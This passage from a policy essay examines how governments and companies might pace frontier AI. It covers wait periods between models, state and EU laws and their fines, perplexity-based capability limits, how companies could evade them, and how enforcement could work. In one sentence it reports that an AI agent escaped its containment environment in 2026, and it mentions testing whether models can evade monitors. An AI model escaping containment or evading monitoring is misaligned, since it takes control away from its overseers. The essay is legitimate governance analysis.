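However, the company can use its older models while it waits. Once those models are fast enough to build a successor within the waiting period, the wait no longer sets a minimum time between models, so the wait would have to get longer as AI improved. Amodei has said Anthropic's own wait could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

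Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks Anthropic should stop altogether and finds a 14-day wait absurdly short. He supposes, optimistically, that once recursive self-improvement takes off, Claude will need six more generations to reach a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would add at most 12 weeks. Six waits of 60 to 90 days could add a year to a year and a half, which might be enough to finish some safety research but wouldn't guarantee that it succeeds.

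### What the law already requires

Three laws show how far governments had gone by early December 2026:

| Law | Status | Whom it covers | Main duties | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million a year | Publish and follow a safety framework, report critical incidents, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
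| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 | Similar large developers | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties normally starting above 10²⁵ operations | Assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

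The American fines are small. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for most of SB 53, takes in enough to cover a $1 million fine in about 18 hours, and the leading companies do so much faster. A company would notice a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue, or 11 days' worth, but a lead of several months may still be worth more.

SB 53 may have more effect by making a company's own promises enforceable. A large developer that fails to follow its published safety framework breaks the law. It can still weaken the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. The law therefore lets a company withdraw a promise openly, as Anthropic did when it gave up its promise to pause.

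The European Commission can also restrict a dangerous model or order it withdrawn from the European market. None of the three laws limits how fast a company may develop AI. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes federal duties that go beyond California's and New York's, including regular risk reports and independent evaluation.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei used to think that detailed rules were premature, because nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take. Anthropic instead supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices and incidents. By June 2026 Amodei wanted a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies American aircraft. Government or authorised private testers would examine the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate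 the others. The government could block the release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

In November he proposed federal legislation based on five principles, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. Companies must assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
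2. The government or licensed testers must test models, with the power to block both releases and internal training.
3. Outside evaluators must have employee-like access to the companies.
4. Companies must wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one.
5. Companies may not train or deploy models beyond certain levels of capability without matching gains in safety and security.

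The power to block training is an important addition to the June plan because a regulator that controlled only releases would have little influence over models that companies use internally.

Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and he doesn't think obeying the rules should protect a company from lawsuits for carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees on both points. They are probably right about lawsuits. A developer often learns of a danger before regulators do. If meeting the official standard protected it from lawsuits, it would have less reason to address dangers the standard left out.

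OpenAI published its own framework for federal law shortly before Amodei's June essay. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's plan is far more specific about overriding state laws than about how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing. Amodei's principles face a similar difficulty, because no one can enforce a wait on "significantly more capable" models until someone decides how to measure capability.

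### Limits on capability

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

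The measure is perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a few days earlier. A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower figure means better prediction. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), loss has remained a good measure of progress while many other tests have become obsolete.

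Pachocki also published OpenAI's own figures, which he said gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). A company that wanted only to look responsible could have proposed the measure without publishing its results.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's figures in return. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss describes a model after pretraining, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the model for doing tasks well. Much of the recent progress has come from that second stage. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models, with scores from Anthropic's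 version of an index that combines many tests:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, even though o3 was more capable. It could also push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which may make models harder to align.

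Kaplan wants to supplement loss with a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He would have auditors inside the companies verify the results. This would be harder to administer than a single number, but it would come closer to measuring what people fear.

### How companies could get around a limit

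*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of cheating. A developer could train a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity would be infinite, which is the worst possible score.

Auditors would spot that trick at once. They could look for subtler ones by reading the training code and data, or by giving the model a little extra training to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would still be hard to judge. For example, a company might change how it trains models for good technical reasons and happen to make perplexity worse.

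Companies could evade limits on research by relabelling it. If the law capped the computing power they could spend on making AI more capable, they would be tempted to call some of that work safety research or product development. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to write a definition that is hard to evade in this way. When in doubt, they would count an activity as capability research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than missing work that speeds AI up. The simplest rule would count everything an AI company does, but then companies couldn't move computing power from capability research to safety research.

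A company can also obey a limit while saving up discoveries for later. If better methods make training six times as efficient over a year, a company that keeps researching but trains nothing larger will have a sixfold improvement ready when the limit ends. It could then catch up quickly, and thieves could steal the unused methods before then. Larsen and colleagues still think a limit on perplexity would be worth having, since even a temporary delay gives people time to prepare. They would like it much more if it also restricted stockpiling unused methods and if a reasonable third party judged compliance.

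### Thresholds that go out of date

California and New York count training operations partly because a company knows before it starts roughly how many it will use. But developers keep finding ways to get the same result with fewer operations. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates this effect by separating progress due to more computation from progress due to better methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

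At that rate, a result that needs 10²⁶ operations today will need 10²⁶/6³, or about 4.6 × 10²³, in three years. At the threefold rate that Scher and colleagues used for their draft treaty, it will need about 3.7 × 10²⁴. Both figures are far below the threshold in the state laws.

The threshold in California's law is already out of date. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, so they would not be "frontier models" under that law. The European Commission can designate a model as risky even if it falls below the EU's threshold. This makes the EU law less likely to become obsolete but gives companies more to dispute.

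As computing requirements fall, newcomers can also enter the field. After three years of sixfold annual gains, 1,000 H100 chips could do in under six days what once took them about three years. A small company could repeat in a week what only the richest companies could do three years earlier. Lawmakers could lower the threshold every year to keep up, but rules written for giant companies would soon apply to start-ups and universities.

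California tries to spare small companies by reserving most duties for those with more than $500 million in revenue. This helps answer the charge of regulatory capture. But a new company with billions from investors and hardly any customers could build a dangerous model and be exempt from most of the law's duties. Such a company may be the least likely to share its competitors' concerns.

A threshold based on capability would avoid this problem. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AI above a given level of capability appears in a country, whoever builds it. But regulators would first need a reliable way to measure capability, and no national law can stop a company abroad.

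### Who would punish a breach?

Punishing someone usually requires the punisher to give something up, as it did in Ostrom's experiments, so everyone may prefer to leave it to others. Governments partly solve this by employing officials to impose penalties. But officials answer to politicians, who may have other reasons to avoid penalties. When the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion in a separate antitrust case in September 2025, President Trump threatened to retaliate with a trade investigation. The Commission would have to expect a similar threat if it fined an American AI company.

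The American government may be just as reluctant if it depends on the company's models for defence or fears that blocking the best American model would help China. A company that expects its government to back down won't take the threat seriously. Smaller penalties that follow automatically from a breach may deter a company better than a drastic one that requires a president's approval.

Enforcement also depends on companies being able to control their own systems. Rules agreed among people do not by themselves make AI systems obey. In 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training after an AI agent escaped the environment built to contain it. The threat of a penalty can lead a company to spend more on control research, but that research may still fail.

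### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also weaken people's existing motives for behaving well. For *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. After four weeks of observation, six of the centres began charging parents 10 shekels, then less than $3, for arriving ten or more minutes late. Late arrivals roughly doubled at those centres and changed little at the four without a fine. When the six centres dropped the fine 12 weeks later, late arrivals stayed at the higher rate.

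One explanation is that the parents had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting, and the fine turned lateness into a service they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini also suggest that the parents hadn't known how the centres might react to lateness, and the small fine showed them that the consequences were mild. A fine of any size may weaken conscience if the first explanation is right, but if the second is right, a larger fine, or one that rises with each offence, should solve the problem.

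The day-care study covered ten centres in one city, so it can't show how common this is, and small charges often work as intended. Haselhuhn and colleagues (2012) found that customers who had paid a late fee at a video rental shop were more likely to return their next film on time, though the effect faded. After Ireland introduced a 15-cent charge on plastic bags in 2002, people used around 90 percent fewer of them. But the day-care result is a good reason to be wary of very small fines where people already feel some obligation.

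A $1 million fine is very small for an AI company. Executives might come to treat it as a cost of doing business, and a company that now volunteers information about its accidents might disclose only what the law requires. Refusing a licence carries less of this risk, because the company can't pay to go ahead anyway.

### How shared goals and enforcement help each other

People who care about the outcome need less enforcement. In the two-developer game, a developer that gives its rival's payoff a weight w gains only 1 − 5w by rushing while the rival holds back. If w is 0.1, a fine of half a point is enough to stop it if the fine is certain to be imposed, compared with a full point for a selfish developer. If the rival rushes, the same care lowers the necessary fine only from 4 points to 3.8. A small amount of care therefore helps most when a developer can count on its rival's restraint, which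 enforcement can assure.

Enforcement also depends on shared goals, because voters, lawmakers and often the industry itself have to want the rules first. Wildeford's *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* uses aviation as its main example. Early airlines voluntarily adopted safety practices and technical standards through their associations, and these later formed the basis of federal rules. Industry leaders also urged Congress to pass the Air Commerce Act of 1926, which let the government license pilots and certify aircraft, because they thought the public wouldn't fly in large numbers until flying was safer.

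AI regulation has partly followed the same pattern. California now requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, which some were already doing voluntarily. Those voluntary frameworks gave lawmakers a model to copy and made it harder to argue that the requirement was impossible to meet.

Wildeford describes a second route, through the courts. Judges often look at what similar companies do when deciding whether a company was negligent. Once most developers test their models for dangerous abilities, one that doesn't may lose a lawsuit over the harm that follows, even if no law requires the tests. But the same rule could make a company hesitate to start a costly safety practice that a plaintiff could later use as the standard of reasonable care.

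Elinor Ostrom's *Governing the Commons* (1990) offers a more general account of how cooperation and enforcement can work together. She compared communities that had shared fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems, some of them for centuries, and found eight features that the lasting ones tended to have. Cox and colleagues (2010) reviewed 91 later studies and found that the evidence broadly supported her principles. AI in late 2026 meets few of them fully:

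| Features of lasting commons | AI in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Clear boundaries around the resource and its users | Falling computing needs keep letting in new developers |
| Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in proportion to benefits | Fixed thresholds quickly stop suiting the technology |
| A say in the rules for most people they affect | Companies have one, but most of the public has very little |
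| Monitors who are users or answer to them | Anthropic has embedded evaluators, and other companies have promised auditors |
| Penalties that grow with the seriousness and number of breaches | New York triples its maximum fine for repeat violations |
| Cheap and quick ways to settle disputes | Rival companies have none for safety agreements |
| Governments that let users make their own rules | Antitrust law makes agreements to slow down risky |
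| Several connected levels of organisation, if the system is large | State, federal and international efforts have few connections |

In the communities Ostrom studied, monitoring reassured honest users that they weren't the only ones keeping the rules. Penalties often started very low. A first offence might bring a farmer a small fine and some embarrassment, which reminded everyone of the rule without driving the offender out. AI regulators could treat a late report similarly, but they would have to respond much more severely to a secret attempt to train a forbidden model, because a single such breach might be catastrophic.

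Ostrom's communities and the early airlines also had decades to correct their mistakes. Wildeford recalls the 1911 dam collapse in Austin, Pennsylvania, which killed 78 people and led to the state's first dam safety law. A global AI disaster might leave no chance to write such a law afterward. Legislators may therefore have to require practices such as embedded evaluation after a few months of trial, and revise the rules as they learn which parts work.
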